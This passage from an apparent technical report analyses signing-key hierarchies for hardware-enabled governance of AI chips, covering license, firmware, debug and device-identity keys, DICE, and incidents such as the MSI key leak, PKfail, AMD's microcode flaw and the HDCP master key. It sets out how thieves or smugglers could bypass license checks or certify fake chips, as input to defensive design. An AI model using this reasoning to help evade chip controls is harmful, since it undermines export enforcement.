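| Root | Install malicious software, after replacing every other role's keys |

The current specification of The Update Framework advises keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it constantly, so it has very little power by design. The specification forbids online keys in any role that users' machines ultimately rely on to decide what to install.

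Many projects also keep the snapshot key online for convenience, which leaves the targets key as the main barrier to a malicious update. Thomson Reuters (2026) does this in its TUF repository. Files signed with online keys there expire after about a week, and the root and targets files expire after about a year. Its root and targets roles each require one signature, and the same person provides both. Samuel and colleagues recommend at least two signatures for each of these roles, even in small projects. They also warn that keys stored together are no safer than a single key.

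TUF has a safe way to replace root keys, which Fedora lacked. Both the old root keys and the new ones must sign the new root file. If the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new file needs two from the old keys and three from the new. A machine that has been off for years can download each root file in order and check the signatures on each one. A thief with only one of two required root keys can't take over, and the project can replace the stolen key. But if a thief has enough keys to sign a root file alone, the specification calls safe recovery "nearly impossible" and advises assuming that attackers have already installed malware.

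The targets role can delegate some of its authority. In a trial with PyPI, which distributes Python software libraries, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, which could sign only that library's files. *Diplomat* (2016), a later design based on the same idea, could protect over 99% of PyPI's users even if an attacker controlled the site undetected for a month. Uptane adapts the four roles to the small computers in vehicles, which suggests that they could also work for a chip's firmware.

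These protections depend on the machines that receive the updates checking them carefully. *CVE-2026-23992* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of software flaws, describes a TUF program that accepted a root file setting the number of required signatures to zero. The program would then install an update that nobody had signed.

### Separate keys for licenses, firmware, attestation and debugging

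A chip regulator and a chipmaker could divide their authority in the same way, with a separate chain for each purpose.

| Purpose | Where the signing key could be | Limits in its certificate | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses | Online, at the regulator | One compartment, license signing only | License that compartment's chips |
| Firmware | Offline, at the chipmaker | One product, firmware signing only | Make altered firmware boot on that product |
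| Attestation | At the factory | One product and factory, certifying device keys only | Certify fake chips |
| Debug access | Offline, at the chipmaker | One product, unlock messages only | Open that product's chips to inspection and tampering |

Debug access is a mode that lets engineers examine the inside of a faulty chip. It can expose secrets or let someone change the license meter, so each unlock message should work on only one chip and include a nonce from that chip. Engineers need few such messages, so the chipmaker can have several people approve each one.

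Nvidia already uses one chain to certify its devices and another to sign reference measurements, the hashes of genuine firmware that a verifier compares with a device's attestation. Nvidia's *COSE Validation* describes the second chain, which has its own root and a separate intermediate for each product. A thief who stole a factory's key could certify a fake device but could not add altered firmware to the approved list. Someone who stole a measurement-signing key instead could add that firmware but would still need a real device to run it.

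The division is less clean on a chip whose firmware enforces the other rules, because a stolen firmware-signing key defeats those rules too.

Licenses don't fit TUF's rule that a key kept online should do little harm if it alone is compromised. If each of 4,000,000 chips needs a new license every eight days, the regulator must sign 500,000 licenses a day, so the license-signing keys have to be online. An attacker who gets one of these keys can unlock chips, whereas TUF's online timestamp key is nearly harmless alone.

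The regulator could fix this by requiring two signatures from different roles. Each quarter, an offline key would sign a list of the permitted chips in each compartment, with an allotment of 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> cycles for each chip, about what a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second uses in 90 days. The online key would release the allotment in weekly portions, and the chip would reject any license that exceeded its remaining allotment. Someone who stole the online key could release a permitted chip's cycles early, but could not run a smuggled chip that was not on the list. The offline HSM would need to sign only 400 lists a quarter.

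TUF can also recover from an attack like the one on Petrie's 2024 design in which a thief disables a chip with an enormous license ID. In TUF, the thief raises a file's version number so far that users' machines reject genuine updates as out of date. When the root role replaces the stolen keys, the machines delete the affected files and restart the version count. A chip could similarly record the highest license ID separately for each license-signing key. When the regulator replaced a stolen key, the new key's licenses could start from one, and the chip would refuse all of the old key's licenses.

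### The root still reaches everything beneath it

Intermediate keys reduce the damage from the most likely thefts, because they are used for the daily work that exposes a key to attack. They do not reduce the damage from a stolen root key. Samuel and colleagues point out that a chain of single keys fails if a thief gets any key in it, so each added level also gives thieves another target.

In the example fleet, suppose the offline root has a 0.1% yearly chance of theft and each of the 400 license-signing keys still has a 1% chance. The expected exposure rises from 40,000 chips a year to about 44,000, because the root adds 0.1% of 4,000,000. The yearly chance of losing the whole fleet is 0.1%, which is a tenth of the chance with a single online key covering every chip, but far higher than the near-zero chance with 400 independent keys. Like a flaw shared by all the HSMs, the root creates a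 way for one compromise to expose the whole fleet, though the root is a deliberate part of the design.

A quorum helps most at the root, where signing is rare and delay does little harm. If using the root key required two of three shares, each with an independent 0.1% yearly risk of theft, the chance of a root theft would fall to about three in a million per year.

The chipmaker could also use several roots, as AMD does. As with compartments, a thief is more likely to get one of the roots, but each root covers only one product family.

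On some hardware, customers can add a source of authority for attestation that doesn't depend on the manufacturer. The ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots where a customer can install its own certificates, so a data center could still recognize its own cards after someone stole Nvidia's root key. The separate security chips described in Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* support only certificates under an Nvidia root.

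A license-checking chip can't rely on its owner to help replace a stolen root key, because the owner may be the smuggler. The designers could instead store the hashes of two root keys in the chip's fuses and keep the second private key unused in another building. If a thief stole the first private key, the regulator could use the second to sign an order for chips to stop accepting the first. Chips that received the order would reject the stolen key, but an offline chip in a smuggler's hands would keep accepting it.

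## The firmware-signing key and its power over the other keys

A license hierarchy works only if the chip checks the licenses. In Petrie's 2024 design, whoever can sign firmware can replace the regulator's public key or remove the check. On a chip running firmware altered this way, the regulator gets no protection from having 400 separate license-signing keys or from keeping the root key in a safe.

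An attacker may be able to get around the licenses without stealing the firmware-signing key. Petrie points out that a chip will run any signed release that its rollback counter allows. If any past release has a flaw that lets an owner skip the license check, owners who haven't raised the counter past that release can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

### A graph of which key overrides which

In the graph below, an arrow from one key to another means that someone with the first key can replace or bypass the second.

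```
firmware root key
        |
        v
firmware-signing key  <----  debug key
        |
        v
license root key
        |
        v
license-signing keys (400)
```

Each root key can certify new signing keys below it, and the debug key can unlock a chip, letting someone bypass its firmware checks. No arrow leads upward from the license keys because a thief with them can write licenses but can't change firmware.

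To find a key's true reach:

1. Start at the stolen key and follow the arrows. The thief gains the powers of every key along the way.
2. Count only the chips on which each arrow works. A firmware-signing key for one product gives no power over chips of another product.
3. Where a chip requires two signatures, follow the arrow only if the thief has both keys.
4. Find out how long each arrow would last after the theft. If the chipmaker can't make a chip reject the stolen key, the arrow lasts as long as the chip.

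In the example fleet of 4,000,000 accelerators, a license-signing key reaches 10,000 chips. The firmware-signing key can't sign licenses, but following the arrows shows that it reaches all 4,000,000 chips.

The graph also shows where extra protection is wasted. Suppose the license root key and the firmware-signing key each have a 0.1% yearly chance of theft. The chance of losing the whole fleet through one of them is then about 0.2% a year. If the regulator protects the license root key with a two-of-three quorum, the chance falls only to about 0.1%, because the firmware-signing key is as easy to steal as before. Protecting both keys this way would reduce it to about six in a million.

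Whether the firmware-signing key also overrides the chip's device key depends on the design. If firmware can read the device key, altered firmware can sign a false attestation. Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-center chips, prevents this by allowing only code in the boot ROM to use the device key, according to its specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). That code signs a certificate containing a hash of the firmware it is about to start. Altered firmware with a valid signature would still boot, and the hash would reveal the change only if someone requested an attestation and compared the hash with a list of approved firmware.

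### A separate firmware key for each product line

The chipmaker can limit the damage from a stolen firmware-signing key by using a different key for each product line and burning the hash of its public key into the fuses of that line's chips. If the example fleet had five product lines of 800,000 chips each, a stolen key would work on 800,000 chips instead of 4,000,000.

The chipmaker would have five keys to guard and would have to sign any fix to shared code five times. It would also have to choose the divisions before making the chips, because nobody can change the fuses later. A theft would be easier to recover from, because the chipmaker would have to replace the key on only one product line.

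The benefit of using a separate firmware-signing key for each product is smaller than a count of the affected chips would indicate, because smugglers mostly want the newest and fastest chips, which are likely to share a key. The product divisions also may not match the license compartments. If the regulator assigns compartments by customer and most customers own several products, a stolen firmware key would affect some chips in almost every compartment.

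### A second signature from the chip's owner

Caliptra requires a signature from the chip's owner as well as the chipmaker. The boot ROM checks new firmware in this order:

1. It hashes the list of the chipmaker's keys that comes with the firmware, and compares the result with a hash that the factory burned into the fuses.
2. It reads an index number that selects a key from the list, and checks that the key supplied for verifying the signature matches that entry.
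3. It hashes the owner's public keys and compares the result with the owner's hash in the fuses, if there is one.
4. It checks that no fuse marks the chipmaker's selected key as revoked.
5. It verifies the chipmaker's signature, then the owner's.
6. It checks the hashes of the firmware's contents, then compares the version number with the rollback counter.

The chipmaker's list has room for four keys of the ordinary type, each with a revocation fuse. After a theft, the chipmaker can sign with another key from the list and tell owners to revoke the stolen one, but a smuggler would leave the fuse unset. All four keys have the same power, so the spares make recovery easier without reducing what a thief could do before the stolen key is revoked.

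The chipmaker can also add a second, quantum-resistant signature. A thief would then need two of the chipmaker's private keys, but could steal both in one break-in if the chipmaker stores them together.

Requiring the owner's signature prevents someone who stole only the chipmaker's key from booting altered firmware on the owner's chips, whether to spy on them or to disable them, but only if the fuses contain a hash of the owner's key. If those fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware, so a thief can generate their own. The chip includes a hash of the owner key in its attestations, which would at least let the real owner detect the change.

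Giving the chip's owner a second firmware-signing key does little for license enforcement, because the owner may be a smuggler who would sign firmware that skips the license check. To protect the licenses, the regulator would have to hold the second key, and the factory would have to burn that key's hash into the fuses before selling the chip. The regulator would then have to approve every firmware release, which could delay an urgent security fix.

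Either arrangement makes repair depend on two organizations. An owner that lost its private keys could no longer update chips whose fuses hold its key hash. Caliptra reduces this risk by letting the hash cover a list of owner keys, so an owner that loses one can switch to another. Someone who bought the chip secondhand might still need the previous owner's help.

### License keys hardwired in silicon

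Moving the regulator's public key from firmware to fuses would not be enough, because altered firmware could skip reading the fuses. The license check, and the circuit that stops the chip when the check fails, must also be built so that firmware cannot change or bypass them.

Petrie's 2025 design does this with thousands of security blocks. Each block controls a small but essential operation, such as routing data, and treats everything outside itself as untrusted. Firmware only carries nonces out of the blocks and licenses back in. Altered firmware could disable the chip by withholding licenses, but it couldn't run the chip without them. The graph for this design therefore has no arrow from the firmware-signing key to the license root key.

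Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. The main drawback is that nobody can change the blocks. A bug in the license check would last as long as the chip, and the chip would never stop accepting licenses signed with a stolen key. Using different keys for different batches would limit the damage from a stolen key. Designers could hardwire only a root key and let it certify replaceable license-signing keys, but each block would then need extra circuitry to check certificates.

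A chipmaker also can't add the blocks to chips it has already sold. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly estimate that adding similar built-in enforcement hardware to all leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. They expect chips with the hardware to displace older ones in frontier AI development after 3.7 to 7.9 years in total.

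### Approval by several parties

Petrie and Aarne want rules that can change as AI does, so they propose a processor that monitors an AI chip and accepts updates to its own rules. To prevent one party from abusing this power, the processor would accept an update only once it had found valid signatures from at least *k* of *n* listed parties, counting each party once.

Larger changes could require more signatures. With five parties, for example, changing a computing limit within a fixed range might take three signatures, while replacing the whole firmware might take four. A thief with three private keys could then adjust the limit within that range, but would need a fourth to remove the license check by replacing the firmware.

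A higher threshold also makes it easier to block updates. If an update needs *k* of *n* signatures, *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop it by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. Two parties could block a security fix that the other three wanted under a four-of-five rule, while it would take three to block one under a three-of-five rule.

Petrie and Aarne also let an update change who may approve future updates and how many signatures are needed. Such an update should require the highest threshold. If three parties were enough to make such an update, they could remove the other two and then approve anything, getting around the four-signature rule.

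The code that counts signatures needs the same protection. If the boot ROM accepts the firmware containing that code with the chipmaker's signature alone, a thief with the chipmaker's key can replace it. On existing chips, whose ROM may check only one signature, the parties could instead divide the firmware-signing key into shares and sign together. The ROM would check one ordinary signature and couldn't require more shares for larger changes, so every update signed with that key would need the same number of shares.

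An owner might also refuse an update. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license specify the oldest firmware version it works with. If licenses lasted three months, an owner could delay an update by about three months at most. After a key theft, this would move licensed owners to firmware that trusts a new set of signers. It would not affect a chip already running altered firmware, because such a chip needs no license.

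Designers could also make some rules permanent. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimum set of rules that no update could remove and that an owner could always fall back on, at reduced performance. Even someone who stole enough keys to approve any update could not shut such a chip down completely. But if the fallback rules had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation.

### The 2023 MSI leak

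PCs and servers also depend on signed firmware, and their makers have already lost control of important keys. In 2023, a ransomware group called Money Message published private keys stolen from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) found firmware-signing keys for 57 products and, for 166 products, keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks the first firmware that runs when a PC starts.

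The second number is uncertain. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* gives it as 116, also citing Binarly. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), Matrosov and Pagani, both of Binarly, say only that the Boot Guard keys affected more than 100 MSI devices.

MSI can revoke its ordinary firmware-signing keys, though Kaspersky's *MSI leak* predicts that this will take months or years. Nobody can revoke the Boot Guard keys, because the hash of the root public key is burned into the chipset's fuses. The affected PCs will accept firmware signed with those keys for as long as the PCs are in use.

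Separate keys alone would not have prevented this. MSI seems to have had many already, since Binarly describes a "vast number" of private keys in the leak, but the intruders got them in one theft. It would have helped to store the keys apart, preferably in HSMs from which they could not be exported.

Separate keys for each manufacturer would have limited the damage from another leaked key, which Binarly also found on devices from HP, Lenovo, AOPEN, CompuLab and Star Labs. This key can sign parts of the firmware and unlock debug access, so Binarly considers it more powerful than the Boot Guard keys. It may be left over from development, and production machines should reject such keys. Binarly also reported that leaked Boot Guard keys affected Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro devices. Supermicro disputed this, telling PC Gamer that, based on its review so far, the MSI breach did not affect its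 products (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*).

### PKfail, the shared test keys

In July 2024, Binarly disclosed that many PC makers had shipped products with test Platform Keys meant only for development. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) gives the total as 813 products. A Platform Key is at the top of the hierarchy that controls what software a PC may start, so someone with its private half can enroll other keys and use them to approve malicious software.

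Many of the test keys came from AMI, a company that supplies firmware to PC makers, and had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that nothing in the software checked for such warnings. In January 2023, someone posted one AMI test key publicly on GitHub, where it stayed until June.

Matrosov and Pagani found 22 different test keys in a collection of 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years. About 10% of the images contained a test key. One key appeared in 483 products from Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro.

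Each manufacturer was supposed to create its own Platform Key. If they had all done so, a leak at one would not have exposed the others' products. A separate key for each product line would have reduced the damage further.

The problem was also easier to fix than MSI's, because owners can replace a Platform Key without changing the hardware. Microsoft and its partners released a tool to replace the key, and as of October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no vulnerable firmware that year. For an AI chip, the equivalent precaution would be a fuse that makes production chips reject test keys.

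### AMD's microcode signing flaw

In February 2025, AMD disclosed that Google researchers had found a way to forge signatures on its microcode, the code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. The researchers didn't need AMD's private key, because they found that AMD's signature check relied on an example key from a US government standard. They also found that AMD had used the same key from the first generation of its Zen processors through at least the fourth.

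The flaw affected five generations of processors, Zen 1 through Zen 5. AMD lists its EPYC 7001, 7002, 7003, 9004 and 9005 server series among the affected products, but doesn't say how many chips are affected. Exploit Intel's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2024-36347*, also includes the Instinct MI300A, which combines ordinary processor cores with an AI accelerator. An attacker needs administrator access to the machine, which a smuggler would have. AMD had received no reports of real attacks, according to MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025).

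AMD sent fixes for most of its older server processors to computer makers in December 2024. Each maker then had to release its own update. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warned in April that machines without that update remained vulnerable and couldn't load AMD's newest microcode, including later security fixes.

Giving each generation its own private signing key would not have stopped the forgeries, because the weakness was in the check. In the graph, such a flaw is like a firmware-signing key that anyone can use. A different secret key in each generation's check might have delayed attackers each time, but only until they extracted the new key from a chip. CHIPS Alliance advises designers to assume that any secret built into every chip has little value and will be worthless within a number of quarters.

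## Keys unique to each chip

If every chip of a design contains the same secret, that secret is only as safe as the least protected chip. As CHIPS Alliance points out, an attacker in the supply chain can take one chip apart to read the secret, and nobody will raise an alarm over one missing part. If each chip has a different secret, the same attack reveals only the secret of a chip that no longer works.

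A regulator could use device keys to do more than prove that a chip is genuine. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that sign reports of how much computing they have done, answer location checks, and prove their identity to other chips before joining a cluster. Someone who stole a chip's device key could falsify all of these.

### How a chip derives its keys

The standard method is the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which comes from an industry standards body. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what the chip does each time it resets:

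1. It reads its unique device secret (UDS), which is usually a random number in its fuses.
2. It hashes the first firmware that is about to run.
3. It combines the UDS and the hash into a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
4. It erases any copies of the UDS from memory and blocks access to it until the next reset.
5. It starts the firmware and gives it the CDI.

For the third step, the manufacturer can choose either of two formulas:

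```
CDI = H(UDS || H(firmware))
CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))
```

H is a hash function, || joins two values end to end, and HMAC mixes a message with a secret key. HMAC gives the UDS more protection, but both formulas work in only one direction, so firmware that has the CDI and knows its own hash can't work out the UDS.

Changing the firmware changes its hash, which makes the chip produce an unrelated CDI, so malware that replaced the genuine firmware would not receive the genuine firmware's CDI. The standard also requires the chip to withhold the UDS while its debug port is open, so a thief with the chipmaker's debug key could not use debug mode to read the UDS.

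Google's *Open Profile for DICE* adds a way to turn these secrets into signing keys, and lets each stage of firmware repeat the process for the next:

```
CDI[1]      = KDF(UDS, H(inputs for stage 1))
CDI[n+1]    = KDF(CDI[n], H(inputs for stage n+1))
key pair[n] = KeyPair(CDI[n])
```

KDF, a key derivation function, does a similar job to HMAC. The inputs include the stage's code, its settings, the public keys the chip uses to verify firmware signatures, and whether the chip is in debug mode. A chip therefore has different keys in debug mode than in normal use.

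The chip also derives a key pair directly from the UDS, and the provisioning authority certifies the pair's public key at the factory. The UDS key signs a certificate for the first stage's key, which signs one for the second stage's key, and so on. Each certificate lists the hashes used to derive the key it certifies, so a verifier can follow the chain from the factory to the firmware now running.

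If a flaw in the second stage leaks its CDI, an attacker can compute keys for the third stage and everything after it, and can claim that those stages are running any firmware at all. But the attacker can't compute the first stage's CDI. The chipmaker can release a corrected second stage, which gets a new CDI, and verifiers can reject certificates that list the old hash. A leak of the UDS can't be repaired this way, because every other secret in the chain depends on it.

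### Caliptra's factory identity

Caliptra uses DICE. A chip gets its factory identity in four steps:

1. Caliptra generates a 512-bit random seed, or an HSM at the factory supplies one, and the factory burns it into the fuses.
2. When the chip starts, Caliptra's hardware computes the UDS from the seed, uses it to derive the factory identity key, and erases the UDS.
3. Caliptra outputs a certificate request that contains the public key.
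4. The provisioning authority, an HSM connected to the production line, signs a certificate for that key.

The private key never leaves Caliptra. The certificate expires in the year 9999, and nobody can renew the identity, because the seed is permanent.

The fuses hold the seed in scrambled form. The key that unscrambles it is the same in every chip of that design, so CHIPS Alliance's warning about common secrets applies to it. The scrambling delays an attacker who has read the fuses, but only until someone extracts the common key from any chip. Building the fuses so that reading them ruins the chip gives longer-lasting protection. A thief could then no longer copy the chip's own key and let the chip go on to its buyer, and would have to slip a counterfeit into the supply chain to use the key.

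### Adding randomness after delivery

An attacker might still learn a chip's factory secret before the buyer receives the chip, so Caliptra has fuses for 32 bytes of extra randomness that the owner can add after delivery. At the next reset, the chip derives a new local identity key from the factory secret and the added randomness. Someone who has only the factory secret can't compute this key. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the chip mix the owner's input with a random number of its own, so even the owner doesn't learn the final value.

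The risk arises when the owner first registers the new key. The factory key signs the new key's certificate, so a thief with the factory secret could sign one for a false key. The owner therefore needs other evidence that the key came from the chip, such as a direct connection to it in a secure room. After registering the key, the owner should reject any other local identity that the factory key signs for that chip.

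Owner-added randomness doesn't help if an attacker reads the fuses later, for example while the chip is back at the manufacturer for repair. The fuses can also run out, so a secondhand buyer may be unable to add more randomness. *Identities and Root Keys* describes how OpenTitan, another open-source security design, gives each chip one identity tied to its maker and another tied to its owner. The owner's identity depends on a seed that the chipmaker supplies when the chip changes hands, so each new owner can have a new identity.

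A fresh identity would help a regulator only if the regulator registered the new key and stopped accepting the factory one. A smuggler who had extracted the factory secret would prefer to keep using the old identity. For buyers it considered risky, the regulator could have an inspector add the randomness at a supervised site before delivery.

### AMD's version-bound keys

The attestation key in AMD's server processors depends on a secret unique to the chip and on the versions of its security-critical firmware. When AMD fixes a flaw in that firmware, it raises a version number, and the updated chip gets a new key. Someone who used the flaw to steal the old key could still impersonate the chip, but only as one running the old firmware, which customers can refuse to accept.

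A version number is weaker evidence than a hash. A thief with the firmware-signing key could sign altered firmware and give it the same version number as the genuine release. A key that depends only on the chip and the version number would stay the same, so the chip's attestations would look normal, but a DICE key would change because the altered code has a different hash.

AMD also lets customers download certificates for firmware versions it hasn't released yet, so that they can update without waiting. For its Milan processors, the four version numbers allow about 537 million combinations per chip, so AMD could hardly have recorded a public key for each combination at the factory. Its servers presumably store a secret for each chip, or can compute one, and work out the public keys on request. If so, a thief who copied those secrets could impersonate every processor they cover, which a stolen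 list of public keys would not allow.

### Random secrets and computed secrets

A chipmaker can give each chip a random secret, or compute each secret from a master key and the chip's serial number:

```
random:    UDS = a new random number for each chip
computed:  UDS = HMAC(master key, serial number)
```

With computed secrets, the chipmaker doesn't need a database, because it can work out any chip's keys from the serial number, even years after selling the chip. A thief who extracts one chip's secret can't use it to find the rest, since the secrets look unrelated without the master key. But anyone with the master key can compute them all. In the example fleet, theft of the master key would expose all 4,000,000 chips, along with any that the factory later made with the same key. Nobody could repair the chips already sold, because their secrets are in fuses.

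The database that computed secrets make unnecessary would be small. One of Google's methods stores a 64-byte hash of each chip's public key, so the whole fleet would need 256 megabytes. The database would contain no secrets, so a thief who copied it would learn how many chips there are but couldn't sign anything. It would still need protection against false entries.

Google's profile includes three ways to give chips secrets and vouch for their keys:

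| Method | Where the secret comes from | Who certifies the public key | What a thief would target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate in advance | A secure facility, which sends it to the factory | The facility, before the chip gets the secret | The secrets on their way to the chips |
| Factory authority | Randomness from inside the chip, mixed with randomness from the factory | A signer at the factory | The signer's key |
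| Certify on demand | The same mixture | An online authority that checks the maker's list of public-key hashes | The online authority's key, or the list |

Android has moved away from putting private keys into devices at the factory. Some of these keys leaked, and people copied them to other devices. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that those devices produced attestations that looked valid until Google revoked the keys. Revocation could also disrupt services for owners of the original phones.

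Under the new system, each phone generates its own key pair, and the manufacturer uploads only the public key to Google. The phone later uses its private key to request certificates for the keys it will use in attestations. Bires (2022) says in *Upgrading Android Attestation* that these certificates generally last up to two months, and that Google can refuse new ones to phones running software with a known compromise. Android 12 introduced the system, and Android 15 requires it.

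### The HDCP master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) illustrates the risk of deriving every device's key from one master key. HDCP encrypts video sent from a device such as a Blu-ray player to a television, and checks that both devices are licensed. In version 1, a central authority computed each device's private key from that device's public key and a single master key.

In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues warned in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that the private keys from enough devices would reveal the HDCP master key. In September 2010, someone posted the master key online, and Intel, whose subsidiary ran the licensing, confirmed it was genuine (Dark Reading, *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*). In the 38C3 talk *The master key* (2024), the people who posted it said they had derived it themselves.

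The leak defeated both of HDCP's protections. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that an eavesdropper could now compute the private keys of two connected devices and decrypt the video passing between them. An unlicensed manufacturer could also make keys that any HDCP device would accept.

HDCP had a revocation list, but it could block only the keys of known devices, and anyone with the master key could make new keys that weren't on the list. Version 2 replaced the system with a design based on standard encryption, as *Reposted* (2012) describes.

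HDCP failed partly because of its unusual mathematics, which Crosby and colleagues had recommended replacing with standard cryptography. If a chipmaker used HMAC to compute each chip's secret from a master key, an attacker could collect thousands of these secrets without learning the master key. But an intruder or a corrupt employee could still copy the master key from the chipmaker, with the same result as in 2010.

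### What one stolen device key is worth

In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted device attestation keys from current server processors, so a regulator should expect some keys to leak. If each chip has its own key, a thief can use a stolen key to impersonate only the chip it came from. However, many machines could use that key unless verifiers check for duplicates.

Suppose it costs $20,000 to extract a key, and someone wants 10,000 machines to pass as approved chips. If each verifier checks only that a machine has a genuine key, they can all use copies of one key, at $2 per machine. If verifiers also look for duplicates, every machine needs a different key, which multiplies the cost by the number of machines, to $200 million. These numbers are made up, and the cost per key would probably fall with practice.

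A central server that receives every chip's attestations could look for duplicates in three ways:

- **Location:** If two landmarks 1,000 kilometers apart both get replies from the same identity within a thousandth of a second at the same time, at least two machines have the key.
- **Total use:** A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second can complete about 1.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles a day. If the signed reports from one identity add up to more than that, they come from more than one machine.
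- **Sequence:** Each chip could number its attestations. Two machines that copied the same key would eventually use the same number, unless the thief kept them in step.

Separate verifiers would miss most duplicate keys, because each might see only one of the machines sharing a key. To catch the duplicates, they would have to send what they see to a shared server, which could then track every chip. Android limits such tracking by giving each app a different attestation key. It also splits Google's servers so that the one that checks a phone's identity can't see which attestation keys the phone is requesting. A chip regulator could similarly let cloud customers check that a chip is genuine without learning its permanent identity, while the regulator's own server looked for duplicates.

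Finding a duplicate key doesn't reveal which machine is the original. If the owner extracted the key, the regulator can revoke it. If a thief copied it before delivery, revoking it would also lock out an honest buyer. The buyer could recover by adding randomness to the chip and registering the new identity in person.

Some misuse produces no duplicates. An owner could extract a chip's key, leave it on an ordinary computer in an approved data center to answer location checks, and ship the chip abroad. If the chip never used the key again, the key would appear in only one place. The smuggler would still need to extract a key for each chip, and an inspector could notice that the chips were missing. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter defense that accepts only processors on a list of those known to be in physically secure places. The list would exclude keys from the smuggler's own chips,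 but not a key stolen from a listed chip.

A few stolen keys could do more damage if the regulator used device keys to limit the size of clusters. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. A project that needed only a few such links would need only a few stolen keys, no matter how many chips the clusters contained.

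### Stealing the provisioning authority's key

A thief who has a provisioning authority's key can certify chips that do not exist. The thief generates a key pair on an ordinary computer, signs a certificate for it, and has a "chip" that passes as genuine. Checking for duplicate keys won't expose the fakes, because each can have its own key. A data center could use the fakes to make unrestricted chips look like governed ones, or to sign false reports of how much computing it had done. It could also trick a customer into sending confidential data to a machine without the protections of a genuine chip.

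The chipmaker can limit this by giving each factory its own authority under the certificate chain described earlier. If eight factories each made 500,000 of the fleet's 4,000,000 chips, revoking one authority would affect 500,000 genuine chips, and the other 3,500,000 would keep valid certificates. But this doesn't limit how many fakes a thief could certify with one factory's key before anyone notices.

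Checking each certificate against production records would close that gap. For each chip, the factory would record a hash of the public key, the production details, and whether the chip passed its tests. OpenTitan gives each chip a 256-bit identifier for tracking it through production, and this identifier can include the chip's wafer and its position on it. A verifier would accept a certificate only if the key and identifier matched a record. A thief who copied a real chip's identifier onto a fake chip would still fail, because the fake chip's public key would not match the recorded hash.

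The thief would then need to steal the authority's key and also add false records. The records should be on a separate system with different administrators, so that one break-in doesn't give access to both. Counting the certificates that the factory's HSM has signed is a weaker check. It would reveal an intruder who used the HSM to sign extra certificates, but not one who had copied the key and was signing with it elsewhere.

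Android's *Remote Provisioning HAL* offers phone makers a similar choice. Google prefers them to upload every phone's public key. A maker that wants to certify keys itself must first pass an audit of its factory's physical security, its signing systems and its plans for responding to a break-in.

Neither approach stops a dishonest factory from uploading keys for chips it never made. In the final phase of Android's plan, the company that makes the phone's main chip records or certifies the public key at its own site, in addition to the phone maker. For AI accelerators, the chip factory and the server maker could each submit a list of keys, and verifiers could accept only keys on both lists. An auditor could also compare the number of keys with the number of chips that passed testing.

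CHIPS Alliance warns of two other attacks on the production line. An attacker could burn the same secret into several chips, or replace a chip's certificate request with one for the attacker's own key. A database that rejects repeated public keys would catch the first attack, because the same secret produces the same public key. The second attack would leave the genuine chip with a certificate that didn't match its key, which the factory could detect by requesting an attestation from every chip before shipping it.

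## Separate keys for batches, customers and regions

Compartments limit the damage from a stolen key only if the chips in each one reject every other compartment's key. Designers can ensure this by storing different public keys in different chips, or by giving every chip the same root key and a compartment number to check.

### Two ways to build a compartment

With separate stored keys, each compartment has its own key pair, and its chips store only the public key from that pair. A license signed with another compartment's key fails the ordinary signature check, so the chip needs no separate check for compartments.

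Labeled certificates are the design described earlier, in which every chip trusts one root and rejects a license if its certificate names another compartment.

| Event | Separate stored keys | Labeled certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of one license-signing key | Exposes one compartment | Exposes one compartment |
| Theft of the root key | There is no common root to steal | Exposes every chip |
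| A flaw in the label check | No effect | One stolen license-signing key works on every chip |
| An owner alters the stored value | The owner can insert their own public key and write their own licenses | The owner can switch compartments, which helps only with a stolen key |
| Replacing a stolen key | Change the public key in every chip in the compartment | Issue a new certificate and tell the chips to reject the old one |

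If firmware stores the public key or checks the label, a thief with the firmware-signing key can defeat either design.

Designers can combine the two by giving each product line its own root. A stolen root would then expose only one product line, and the regulator could still replace a license-signing key by issuing a certificate.

### Batch keys in masks and fuses

Petrie's 2025 off-switch paper advises using different license-signing keys for different batches of chips. Its design also hardwires the public keys into the circuit, because accidental or deliberate errors could occur if the factory wrote them into fuses later. These two aims conflict because every chip made with the same set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of a chip, has the same hardwired keys.

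A small chip leaves room on the mask for several copies, which could each have a different key. But a chip as large as Nvidia's H100 nearly fills the area that a lithography machine can print at once, so the factory would need a new mask for each batch, at least for the layer that contains the keys. Masks for advanced chips are expensive, so separate masks might be practical for four batches of 200,000 chips but not for 80 batches of 10,000.

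Another option is to put all 80 public keys in the mask and use fuses to choose one. If each key takes 512 bits and each bit takes about one transistor, the keys would add 41,000 transistors to each of Petrie's security blocks, roughly doubling its size. With 10,000 blocks, they would use about 1% of an H100's transistors instead of 0.5%.

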